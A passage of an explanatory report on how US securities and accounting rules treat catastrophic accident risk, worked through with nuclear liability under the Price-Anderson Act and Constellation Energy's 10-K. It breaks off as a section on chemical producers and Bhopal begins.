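# How nuclear, chemical, offshore drilling and aircraft companies disclose catastrophic accident risk to investors, and what AI developers could take from them

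## What securities law requires companies to say about accidents that have not happened

Catastrophic accident risk is the chance of a single event whose harm could exceed a company's insurance, its assets or both. Companies that run nuclear reactors, make toxic chemicals, drill for oil at sea or build airliners all face this risk. Many of them sell shares to the public, and in the United States such companies must report regularly on their business, their finances and the dangers to both. Investors could read these reports from Union Carbide before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, from BP before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout and from Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In 2026, some frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, became the first to file prospectuses under the same rules.

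Those rules are based on the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs the reports that companies file once their shares trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes the detailed requirements under both. Companies have no general duty to describe the worst accident they could cause or to estimate how likely it is. What they must disclose depends on a few broad tests that accountants, judges and the SEC developed for other matters, such as unsettled lawsuits, merger talks and cash shortages. These tests can lead to opposite answers about the same possible accident.

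### Where accident risk can appear in a filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The prospectus, which buyers receive, is the main part of it. From then on the company files a 10-K every year, a shorter 10-Q after each of the first three quarters, and an 8-K within days of certain events. Since 1982 one rulebook, Regulation S-K, has governed most of what these documents contain outside the financial statements. Paul Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, writing as the SEC's chairman, complained that it had grown from the size of a gym locker to that of an AI data centre. Accident risk can turn up in five places:

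- The description of the business (Item 101). The company explains what it does and, where the effect is material, what it costs to comply with government regulation. A reader learns here that the company runs reactors or drills in deep water, and who licenses it to do so.
- Risk factors (Item 105). The company discusses what makes its shares speculative or risky. In a prospectus this passage comes near the front, directly after the summary if there is one, and the company must write it in plain English, according to the text of the rule in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*.
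- Legal proceedings (Item 103). The company lists material lawsuits and any government action that it knows to be coming. An accident reaches this part only after it has happened, or after a regulator has found fault.
- Management's discussion and analysis (Item 303). Managers explain the year's results and the company's supply of cash, and point to known events or uncertainties that could change either.
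- The notes to the financial statements. These follow accounting standards instead of Regulation S-K, and they are the only one of the five places that an outside auditor audits.

Securities rules have specific disclosure items for mines and cyber incidents but not for industrial accidents in general, so for those a company has to decide whether a fact is material. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) restates the Supreme Court's definition, under which information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have considered it significant. Applying that definition to an event that may never occur means considering both how likely the event is and how bad it would be.

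### Three tests of likelihood

Accountants follow Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 5 (FAS 5), now codified as ASC 450. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets American accounting standards, adopted it in March 1975. It defines a loss contingency as an existing condition involving uncertainty about a possible loss, where one or more future events will resolve the uncertainty (quoted in Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*). The standard example is a pending lawsuit by an injured customer, where the injury has already happened and a verdict will decide whether the company pays.

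FASB sorted such contingencies into three grades. An event is probable if it is likely to occur, reasonably possible if the chance is "more than remote but less than likely", and remote if the chance is slight. The quotation is FASB's original wording, reprinted in *AU Section 337B*, a text for auditors from the PCAOB, the board that oversees them. According to the summary in the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board's *Accounting for Liabilities of the Federal Government* (1998), a company puts a probable loss on the balance sheet and a reasonably possible one in a footnote, and leaves out a remote one. FASB attached no numbers to the grades, so "slight" could mean one in twenty or one in a million. A guide from the Association of Corporate Counsel, a body of in-house lawyers, stresses the difficulty of working without numbers.

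FAS 5 sets two conditions for accruing a loss, which means charging it against profit before it is paid. The company must be able to estimate the amount reasonably, and it must be probable that an asset had lost value or a liability had arisen by the date of the accounts. The second condition prevents companies from building reserves for accidents that have not happened. Before 1975, some companies kept reserves against uninsured disasters, which allowed them to smooth their profits by adding to the reserve in good years and drawing on it in bad ones. FASB ended this practice. According to an abstract from the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Financial Accounting Standards, No. 5, Accounting for Contingencies*, even insurers, whose business includes covering catastrophes, may not set up reserves for future ones.

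*FASB Statement No. 5*, a 1982 article in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, accepted that companies should not accrue for losses that had yet to happen, but objected that FASB had also treated disclosure of missing or inadequate insurance as generally unnecessary. It argued that a company's lack of insurance is often material in itself, since it can determine whether the company survives. The objection seems right, because managers know for certain whether their company has insurance and can report it without forecasting an accident.

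In 2008, FASB proposed a wider disclosure rule. Companies would have had to disclose some contingencies even when the chance of loss was remote, if they expected a resolution within about a year and the effect could be severe, according to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal. Companies and their lawyers feared that the disclosures would help their opponents in court. The board postponed the changes in November 2010, as Kelley Drye's *Financial Accounting Standards Board Opts to Postpone Changes to Contingencies Disclosure* (2010) reported, and dropped the project in 2012. The proposal would have done little for the disclosure of accident risk anyway, because the risk of a reactor meltdown, unlike a lawsuit, has no expected resolution date.

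Courts judge the materiality of an uncertain event differently, by balancing the probability that it will occur against its anticipated magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), borrowing it from a 1968 insider-trading case about a mining company's ore strike. Basic, a small manufacturer, had three times denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. Shareholders who had sold because of the denials sued when the merger went through. The company argued that talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure, but the Court rejected that threshold. It also borrowed an explanation of why talks can matter while a merger is still unlikely: being bought out ends a small company's existence, so no event is more important to it.

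Under the *Basic* test, a large enough magnitude can in principle make up for a very small probability, which never happens under the accounting grades. But *Basic* determines only whether a fact is material, and a company has no general duty to disclose every material fact. The duty must have another source, such as Item 105 or the need to correct the company's earlier statements.

The SEC chose a third test for management's discussion. Companies must discuss any known event or uncertainty that will, or is "reasonably likely" to, materially change their liquidity, as the SEC staff manual in Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Position and Results of Operations* explains. In late 2020 the SEC extended the "reasonably likely" wording to known events affecting costs and revenues, according to Pillsbury's *Amendments to Reg S-K Items Annexes*. The SEC has said that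 this is a lower bar than "more likely than not". Under its 1989 guidance, managers first ask whether the known event is reasonably likely to occur. If they conclude that it is not, they need not disclose it. If they cannot tell, they must assume that it will occur and disclose it unless they conclude that a material effect is not reasonably likely. The SEC added in a footnote that the *Basic* balancing test does not apply to this part of a filing.

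Neither the accounting standard nor Item 303 requires a company to disclose an event whose probability falls below a threshold, however large the event would be. Only *Basic* allows a greater magnitude to make up for a lower probability.

### A 1-in-10,000 accident that costs 100 billion dollars

Take a company with one hazardous plant. Each year the plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would do 100 billion dollars of harm. The company is worth 50 billion dollars, earns 3 billion a year and, to keep things simple, has no insurance. The expected annual cost of the accident is its probability multiplied by its size:

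0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year.

That is a third of one percent of annual profit. Over a plant's forty-year life, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰, or about 0.4 percent (1 in 250).

The company accrues nothing. It has injured nobody, so it has no liability at the date of the accounts, and the chance that one will arise is slight in any ordinary sense of the word. It also cannot charge the expected loss of 10 million dollars each year as a self-insurance premium, because FAS 5 forbids such reserves. If the yearly odds held for 10,000 years, the accounts would on average show a cost of 100 billion dollars in one year and no cost in the others, so no single year's accounts would show the 10 million dollar average.

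The notes to the accounts can also omit the accident. A company must disclose a potential loss there only if it is at least "reasonably possible", and FAS 5 exempts general business risks altogether. An old exception requires companies to disclose guarantees even when they will almost certainly never have to pay, but running a dangerous plant does not by itself count as a guarantee. Management's discussion can omit the accident too, because managers who trust the 1-in-10,000 figure conclude at the first step that it is not reasonably likely. Managers of a new kind of plant have no record from which to estimate the odds. If they cannot tell whether an accident is reasonably likely, the second step requires them to assume that it will happen.

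The law is less clear about what companies must disclose in their risk factors. Suppose a lawyer reads *Basic* as simply multiplying the probability of an accident by the size of the loss. The result is 10 million dollars, far below the 5 percent of profit that accountants have long used as a rough first test of materiality, so the lawyer advises the company not to disclose the risk. An investor with holdings in hundreds of companies might even agree, because a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing one holding is smaller than the chance that a typical listed company fails for ordinary reasons.

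There are better grounds for disclosure. The court said to balance probability and magnitude in light of the company's whole activity, and this accident would cost twice what the company is worth. The court also explained that merger talks matter early because a merger can mean a company's death, and so would this accident. In addition, the expected cost depends on a probability that nobody can check. No plant has run for 10,000 years, so the estimate comes from engineering models, which may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the models are right and a 10 percent chance that the true probability is 1 in 100. The average probability is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, and the expected annual cost is 109 million dollars, nearly all of it from the possibility that the models are wrong. A reasonable investor could well want to know that a company's prospects depend on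 such an estimate, whatever the estimate is.

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than their 50 billion dollars. They therefore bear only 5 million of the 10 million dollars of expected annual cost, and the rest falls on the people the accident injures, on the company's lenders or on the government. Materiality in securities law depends on what matters to a reasonable investor, and an investor has no financial reason to care about the other 5 million. A company that follows the rules faithfully therefore need not disclose harm beyond the point at which its shares are worthless.

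Most lawyers would put the accident in the risk factors, if only because adding a sentence takes little effort, but that sentence may be all that investors get. Item 105 requires a company to explain concisely how a risk affects it. It does not require a probability, a dollar figure or an account of how the accident would unfold. A company that warns of an accident whose costs "could exceed our insurance coverage and materially harm our business" has probably done enough to comply.

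### Liability for a prospectus and for an annual report

A company's liability for saying too little depends on the document. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration statement, including the prospectus. It allows anyone who bought shares traceable to that statement to sue if it misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The buyer does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or was careless. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

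For a 10-K, investors mostly rely on Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, under which they must prove intent to deceive or something close to it, usually recklessness. They must also show that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss. Silence is treated differently too. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) a unanimous Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even where Item 303 called for the missing information. They have a claim only if the omission turned something the company did say into a half-truth. Section 11 has no such limit, as the court itself noted. If the company in the example left a material accident out of its prospectus altogether, buyers could sue over the gap. If it did the same in its 10-K, the SEC could act, but private investors would have to find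 a sentence that the silence had made misleading. (Companies have gone wrong with exactly such sentences about safety.)

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour against private suits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. A company escapes liability if it labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches meaningful cautionary language, or if the investor fails to prove that the company knew the statement was false. The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings or financial statements prepared under accounting standards, so the notes to those statements fall outside it in every filing. A company going public can still rely on "bespeaks caution", an older court doctrine under which specific warnings can neutralise an optimistic forecast, but it lacks the statute's protection when its liability is strictest.

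A company about to list has reason to warn broadly and predict very little, because plaintiffs could test an estimate of accident odds in its prospectus against later events, while a general warning is nearly impossible to falsify. In later years, the risk factors also normally contain the cautionary language that the safe harbour requires. Cooley's *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks "Risk Factors" Reform* describes risk factors as serving both to convey what most worries managers and to establish a defence for use in court.

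### The risk-factor rule since 2005 and the proposals of 2026

For decades only prospectuses had to contain risk factors. The SEC's 2005 offering reform extended the requirement to 10-Ks for financial years ending on or after 1 December 2005, but exempted the smallest companies. A 10-Q has to report only material changes since the last 10-K, according to a guide from Lexis Practice Advisor. The rule used to require companies to disclose the "most significant factors" that made an investment risky. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) changed this to "material factors", and the National Law Review quotes the commission's hope that companies would write less generic and perhaps shorter disclosures. Companies must now add a summary if their risk factors run past fifteen pages, and must put risks that could apply to any company at the end under a separate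 heading.

It did not work very well, because many companies kept their long lists and put the summary on top, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Highlights State Competition and Disclosure Reform* (2026). In a February 2026 speech, Atkins suggested two remedies. One was a common set of risks, published apart from the annual report, to which companies could refer. The other was a safe harbour for companies that fail to discuss widely publicised events affecting most businesses. He wanted companies to concentrate on "risks that are more distinctive to their business", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). Neither idea would remove much accident disclosure, because the risk of an explosion at a company's own plant is highly distinctive to its business. Such risks might even be easier to find if companies no longer had to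 list general ones such as pandemics and interest rates.

The SEC's formal proposal of May 2026 on filer status could matter much more. It would divide reporting companies into large accelerated filers and non-accelerated filers. The first group would keep the full set of duties, while the second could leave risk factors out of their 10-Ks and 10-Qs, as the smallest companies already may. To be a large accelerated filer, a company would need to have at least $2 billion of shares held by outside investors for two consecutive years and to have been reporting for at least sixty months. The SEC acknowledges that this would give every new registrant, regardless of size, an "on-ramp" of at least five years.

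A company could thus list at a value of a trillion dollars, describe a catastrophic risk in its prospectus, and then leave that risk out of its annual reports for five years. It would still have to give investors a management's discussion and audited accounts but, as the example showed, it would not have to mention a remote accident in either. The proposal would therefore remove the one part of the annual report in which a rule might have required the company to mention it.

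The SEC defends the change by citing the small amount of money involved. Non-accelerated filers would make up about 81 percent of reporting companies but only 6.5 percent of the value of shares held by outside investors. The five-year rule on its own affects few companies. Without it, large filers would be 20.7 percent of registrants instead of 19.2 percent. These figures describe companies already on the market, so they are less reassuring about a year in which some of the most valuable private companies decide to list. The SEC seems to have seen the problem, since it asked in the same document whether "the very largest new registrants" need sixty months at all. Many companies would probably keep publishing risk factors by choice, to retain the cautionary language on which the safe harbour depends, but it is unclear how much they would include.

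None of this was law by late November 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) expected final rules in early 2027 and doubted that the reforms would outlast the current administration. A second proposal, issued on 13 November, covers executive pay and does not list Item 105 or Item 303 among the rules it would amend (SEC, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, 2026). Atkins has promised a third, on the business, risk and governance items of Regulation S-K, and Baker Botts' *Less Is More?* (2026) reported that the SEC was still working on it. Until the SEC adopts a change, Item 105 remains in its 2020 form, and a newly listed company too large for the small-company exemption must include risk factors in its first 10-K.

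## Nuclear operators since 1957: stating the largest possible bill in dollars

American nuclear operators tell investors more about accident risk than the general rules require. In the notes to their audited accounts, they state in dollars the most they could legally have to pay the public after a reactor accident. They can do this because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry owes for any one accident. The Act also splits the cost among the owners of all large reactors and leaves Congress to deal with any harm above the limit.

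### How Congress came to limit liability

Nuclear power began in the United States as a government monopoly. Congress opened it to private companies in 1954, but few were keen to enter. Tests could not rule out a major accident, and the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978), later described the risk of vast liability as the main obstacle to a private industry. Insuring against liability on that scale would have been prohibitively expensive, according to *Senate Report 109-99*.

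Congress at first solved the problem with public money. Private insurers put up as much as they were willing to risk, the government promised to pay the rest up to a total of $560 million, and the operator owed nothing beyond that. In 1975, according to a White House memo now in the Ford Library, private insurance covered $125 million and the government's promise, called an indemnity, covered the other $435 million.

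The 1975 amendments began to shift the government's share to the industry. Each reactor owner now had to promise a payment, called a retrospective premium, that would fall due only after an accident at its own plant or anyone else's. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, by 1978 the 63 licensed plants would have contributed $5 million each, or $315 million of the $560 million total. Private insurers would have contributed $140 million and the government the remaining $105 million. Each new plant reduced the government's share by another $5 million. Once insurers had raised their limit to $160 million, 80 plants were enough to eliminate that share, since 160 + 80 × 5 = 560. American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us* dates this to some time after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

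Meanwhile, an environmental group, a trade union and 40 people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the limit in court as unconstitutional. A federal judge agreed with them in 1977, finding that $560 million bore no rational relation to the possible losses and that the Act encouraged carelessness about safety. Government research gave some support to the first finding. *Accidents and Bookies* (2011), an Environmental Law Reporter article on the ruling, cites the Rasmussen Report, a study sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The study estimated that a major accident at a small plant would cause 92 deaths, 200 injuries and $1.7 billion of damage, about three times the limit.

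The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 1978. It called an accident above the limit an "extremely remote possibility" and noted that Congress had promised to take whatever action was needed to protect the public if one occurred. It also rejected the argument that the limit encouraged carelessness, partly because the Act left the licensing process as strict as before and the utility itself would probably suffer the largest damage in an accident, a claim that was tested nine months later at Three Mile Island.

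### Who would pay today

The operator is liable, up to the limit, for all nuclear damages that courts award to the public, and it must waive most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Victims have no other insurance because ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the two layers of money from which victims would be paid.

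The first is private insurance on the site where the accident happens. An operator must buy the most that insurers will sell, and the NRC's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* raised the required amount from $450 million to $500 million, effective January 2024. Only one pool of insurers sells this cover. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.22 percent of the policy limit. This is one of the few public prices for the risk, but the premium also pays for small claims, expenses and the insurers' return, so it does not imply that insurers expect a total loss about once every 450 years.

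The industry pool pays once the site policy runs out. Each owner owes up to $158,026,000 per reactor, a figure that the NRC (2023) raised from $131,056,000 to keep pace with consumer prices, as it must at least every five years. There are 95 reactors in the pool: 94 in operation and one at San Onofre in California that still participates. If a court finds that claims may exceed the two layers, owners can also be charged a surcharge of up to 5 percent. The largest total for one accident is therefore

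$500 million + 95 × $158.026 million × 1.05 ≈ $16.3 billion.

The limit rises with inflation, the number of reactors and the amount of coverage private insurers will sell, but it is not based on how bad an accident could be. It falls by about $166 million whenever a reactor leaves the pool.

The law also limits the retrospective premium to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so owners together would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year into the pool and would need nearly seven years to pay the full amount. The Congressional Research Service notes that this protects owners' finances but may delay payments to victims. Once payouts pass 15 percent of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for who is paid first.

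If damages exceed $16.3 billion, Congress decides whether and how to compensate the rest. The Act sets out a special procedure for approving further compensation, but it does not specify where the money would come from. Congress could use taxes, charge the nuclear industry or leave some of the harm uncompensated.

The scheme has never had to draw on more than the site policy. In March 2024 Congress gave the NRC another 40 years, until the end of 2065, to bring newly licensed reactors under the scheme. Congress also widened the definition of a nuclear incident, though Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) describes the renewal as the change of a single number. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reported that the NRC had recommended an extension of only ten years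 instead of the usual twenty, mainly because companies were about to deploy new kinds of reactor. Reactors that already have a licence keep their cover for as long as they run, so the extension mostly matters to companies that have yet to build.

### Constellation's note, line by line

Constellation Energy owns all or part of 25 reactors, the largest nuclear fleet in the country. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025 has about a page headed "Nuclear Insurance" in the note on commitments and contingencies.

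The company first gives the limit of $16.3 billion per incident, the $500 million of insurance it buys for each site and the $15.8 billion the industry pool could provide. It then says its own share of the pool "would be approximately $3.5 billion", of which it would have to pay no more than $520 million per incident in any calendar year. It does not show how it calculated these figures, but a reader can work them out from the list of reactors in the business section.

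| Reactors | Number | Constellation's share | Equivalent in whole reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned | 16 | 100% | 16.00 |
| Quad Cities | 2 | 75% | 1.50 |
| Peach Bottom | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Salem | 2 | 42.59% | 0.85 |
| Nine Mile Point Unit 2 | 1 | 82% | 0.82 |
| South Texas Project | 2 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Total | 25 | | 21.05 |

Multiplying 21.05 by $165.9 million, the premium with the surcharge, gives $3.49 billion, and multiplying it by the annual limit of $24.7 million gives $520 million. Without the surcharge, the first figure would be $3.3 billion, so Constellation has assumed the worst case the law allows, although it does not mention the surcharge. If Constellation restarts the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, as it plans to, its maximum will rise by $166 million.

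Constellation would owe this money after a bad enough accident at any large American reactor, including a competitor's. This may help explain why the figure appears in its accounts, because ASC 450 requires companies to disclose guarantees however remote the loss, and a promise to help pay for other companies' accidents looks much like a guarantee. In any case, the statute defines the obligation and its amount, which makes it much easier for accountants to describe than a general risk of accidents.

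The next lines cover damage to the plant itself. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site so that the operator can stabilise and decontaminate a wrecked reactor. Constellation buys $1.5 billion per site from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer whose members are the operators it insures. NEIL returns money to members when claims are low, and Constellation estimates its share for 2025 at $114 million. NEIL can also charge its own retrospective premium if claims are high, up to about $297 million a year for Constellation. It has never done so since it was formed in 1973, but it requires members to hold an investment-grade credit rating or provide some other assurance that they could pay. A separate ceiling limits what Constellation could recover for terrorist attacks within twelve months to $3.2 billion, plus whatever NEIL recovers from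 reinsurers and other sources.

Constellation does not add the two retrospective premiums together. A severe accident at another company's plant could trigger both, and Constellation could then owe up to $817 million in one year ($520 million + $297 million). That is a large sum, but it would not endanger a company whose outside shareholders held about $100 billion of stock in mid-2025.

The note's last lines, on Constellation's own losses, are much less exact than the lines on what it would owe other people. Constellation bears losses that fall within its deductible or exceed its insurance cover, and it warns that uninsured losses "could have a material adverse effect" on its accounts. It does not give the size of the deductible, the value of a two-reactor station or the cost of replacing the lost electricity.

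The risk factors in the same 10-K are more alarming. Constellation warns there that a major incident could cause loss of life and that the resulting liability "could exceed our resources, including insurance coverage". It is hard to see how a liability of $3.5 billion, spread over seven years, could do that. The warning makes more sense if it refers to further charges imposed by Congress, since Constellation says in both the risk factors and the note that Congress could raise money from the industry to pay claims above the limit. It may also just be a broad legal precaution. The risk factor alone would lead a reader to think the company's survival was at stake, although the first half of the note makes the exposure seem modest and known.

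### Three Mile Island: small claims and an expensive clean-up

In March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available for claims from the public. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The insurers later settled a class action over economic losses, and the litigation ended in 2003. According to the NRC, claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of what the site policy alone could have paid.

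The owner, General Public Utilities, suffered most, as the Supreme Court had said the utility would. It lost a reactor that had only just entered service, and the clean-up took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion. *Insurance Coverage for Nuclear Accidents* (2016), an unsigned web article, puts the payment under the plant's property insurance at $300 million. If that is right, insurance covered less than a third of the clean-up, and the company had to get the rest from its customers, other utilities and public funds.

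Before the accident, investors would have had little warning of this. FAS 5, then four years old, gave the company no reason to reserve for such a loss or to mention it in the notes. Even a full description of the Price-Anderson limits would have covered only the smaller part of the bill. The NRC responded by requiring property insurance, because it feared that other operators could not pay for a cleanup either. The $1.06 billion minimum in Constellation's note, one of the more useful numbers in today's filings, comes from that rule.

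### Fukushima: liability without a limit

Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability for an accident. When the tsunami of March 2011 led to radioactive releases from three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) became liable for all the damage they caused. Harm to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Japanese government had to intervene financially.

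Before the accident, TEPCO could not have published a maximum like Constellation's $3.5 billion, because its liability was unlimited. Investors could have learned this from the statute. It was more alarming than anything in an American filing, but it gave them no way to judge how much they might lose. They would have needed an estimate of what a bad accident would cost, which a liability law does not provide.

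When TEPCO closed its books for the year, less than three weeks after the tsunami, it recorded nothing for compensation, saying it still could not estimate the amount. American companies can also wait to record a loss until they can estimate it. Constellation's note avoids this problem for claims by the public, because the maximum is known in advance.

Fukushima also shows what the American figures leave out. The $16.3 billion limit applies to each incident, and the Congressional Research Service counts releases from three reactors at one site as three incidents for the pool. It calculates the limit for an American Fukushima as

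$0.5 billion + 3 × $15.8 billion ≈ $47.8 billion.

On this reading, Constellation's share would be about $10.5 billion instead of $3.5 billion, and its annual limit would rise from $520 million to almost $1.6 billion. Eleven of the fourteen stations in which it has an interest have two working reactors, so it is easy to imagine an accident that doubles its bill. Constellation uses the words "per incident" but gives no example with more than one incident, so a reader could easily take $3.5 billion to be the most that a single disaster could cost it.

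Lost business could be an even bigger problem. Japan shut down all its reactors after the accident, including those at plants the tsunami had not hit. Constellation's reactors produced 89 percent of the electricity from its own plants in 2025, before it bought Calpine, a large gas-fired generator, in January 2026. Constellation acknowledges in its risk factors that an accident anywhere in the world could lead to tighter regulation and weaker public support. It does not say what a few months without its reactors would cost, although it could estimate this from its output and electricity prices without predicting accidents.

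### The probabilities that investors do not see

Constellation gives no probability for any of this. The closest it comes is in its business description, which mentions safety systems that would protect the surrounding area in the "unlikely event of an accident". Yet nuclear engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate such probabilities since the Rasmussen Report of 1975.

Analysts start with something that could go wrong, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often it happens. They then list the safety systems that would have to respond and estimate how often each one fails. They multiply these estimates along each chain of failures to get its frequency, then add up the frequencies of all the chains that end in a damaged core to get the core-damage frequency. In further stages, they estimate how much radiation would escape and what it would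 do to people and property.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that either of two pumps can keep the core cool afterwards. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the frequency of core damage is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or once in 10 million years.

If both pumps depend on one power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the frequency becomes about 0.001 × (0.0001 + 0.001) = 0.0000011, or roughly once in 900,000 years. This makes the accident eleven times as likely as it would be if the pumps failed independently. The tsunami at Fukushima exposed a shared weakness of this kind when it flooded the backup power for several reactors at once. Even if analysts assess every pump and valve correctly, they can greatly underestimate the risk of an accident if they miss a failure that would disable several parts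 together.

Operators use these assessments to support requests to the NRC to change their licences, and a company that wants the NRC to approve a new design must describe its assessment and the results. No securities rule requires them, and Constellation does not give the frequencies in its nuclear risk factor or its insurance note.

An investor could use these figures to estimate Constellation's expected annual cost from accidents. The NRC has long used a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark. If all 94 operating reactors had exactly that risk, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be 1 − 0.9999⁹⁴, or about 0.9 percent a year. If every such accident also used up the whole industry pool, Constellation's expected cost would be 0.9 percent of $3.5 billion, or about $33 million a year. The true figure should be well below that, since Three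 Mile Island damaged a core without costing the pool anything. This estimate is rough because it uses a benchmark instead of plant data, but the core-damage frequency is the only input missing from the 10-K.

Companies have reasons to leave the probability of an accident out of their annual reports. It would look more reliable than it is, and plaintiffs would certainly quote it after an accident. Parts of an assessment could also help a saboteur. But a company could still state that it has assessed the risk, when it last updated the assessment and whether the plant meets the regulator's benchmark. Investors could then tell whether anyone had tried to estimate the risk, which they can't tell from the word "unlikely".

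### New reactor companies

Several companies now sell shares based on reactors they have not yet built. Oklo, a Californian company planning a 75-megawatt plant, listed in 2024 without having run a commercial reactor. Such a company has no accident record and no long history of small failures, so its own estimates depend on design calculations even more than Constellation's do. It can still tell investors what the law would make it pay for an accident, because the liability rules do not depend on experience.

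The rules for small reactors are much more generous. A reactor below 100 megawatts does not join the industry pool, so its owner owes nothing for other companies' accidents. The NRC requires between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, using a formula based on the reactor's size and the local population density. Total liability stops at $560 million, the same limit the Supreme Court considered in 1978. The federal government pays for damage between the insurance and that limit, a gap of at least $486 million. This arrangement ended for large reactors decades ago. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of NuScale, whose design puts up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. A single policy of no more than $74 million would cover all six.

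Congress also lets a plant count several somewhat larger reactors, of 100 to 300 megawatts each, as one for the retrospective premium, provided that the whole plant has no more than 1,300 megawatts. A plant with six 120-megawatt units would owe $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million.

A start-up's maximum liability is far lower than Constellation's mostly because of how the law treats small reactors, though the start-up's plant may also hold less radioactive material. An investor who compared the two companies on this figure would conclude that the start-up is far safer, without learning whether an untested design is more likely to fail. The liability rules may change. The NRC had already been studying higher cover for small reactors, and in 2026 it proposed new licensing rules for microreactors that would also amend its financial protection regulations.

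### Is the limit a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson argue that it spares nuclear companies part of the cost of their most severe accidents and so gives them an unfair advantage over other energy producers. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear complained in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* (2024) that Congress had extended this protection for forty years without a hearing. It also argued that the industry would never have built its first reactor without the Act. The industry largely agrees on that point, since it still regards the Act's limit on liability as a precondition for building new plants.

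Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a guaranteed source of money without requiring them to prove fault, and costs taxpayers little. The American Nuclear Society, a group of nuclear professionals, adds that the government backs insurance against floods, crop failures and bank collapses, and that other laws limit liability for oil spills and medical malpractice. By its count, the insurance pools paid only $151 million in claims in the Act's first 43 years.

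The comparison with floods and banks shows that such subsidies are common, but that is a weak argument that this isn't one. The low payouts are reassuring about ordinary accidents, but we can't learn much from several decades without a catastrophe about an event that might happen once in several centuries. The supporters' best argument is that the money is guaranteed. Unlimited liability is worth only as much as the company can pay, and the Supreme Court observed that a utility might run out of funds early in the claims process. TEPCO's liability was unlimited, and it still needed the state's help to keep paying. American victims can at least count on $16.3 billion from the entire industry, although this argument is weaker for a company worth $100 billion than it was when the typical operator was a local utility.

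Securities law gives companies little reason to describe harm beyond the value of their shares, and Price-Anderson's liability limit sets a much lower threshold. If an accident did $90 billion of harm and counted as one incident, the industry would pay $16.3 billion, including about $3.5 billion from Constellation. Taxpayers or victims would bear the other $74 billion, or 82 percent, unless Congress decided to charge the industry. Critics who say the limit hides the worst accidents from investors are only half right, because it also relieves investors of most of the cost. Even if Constellation's $3.5 billion figure is accurate, readers can learn very little from it about how much damage a reactor could do.

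## Chemical producers since Bhopal: worst-case scenarios filed with regulators but not with investors

Nuclear operators can tell investors the most they would owe the public after an accident because Congress set the amount, but no federal law limits what chemical producers owe for an ordinary plant accident. Since 1999, American plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals have had to estimate how far their worst release could spread and how many people live within its reach, and file those estimates with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Constellation gives its readers no such estimates for its nuclear plants, and two of the largest chemical producers leave theirs out of the risk factors they now publish.

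### Union Carbide and the bill for Bhopal

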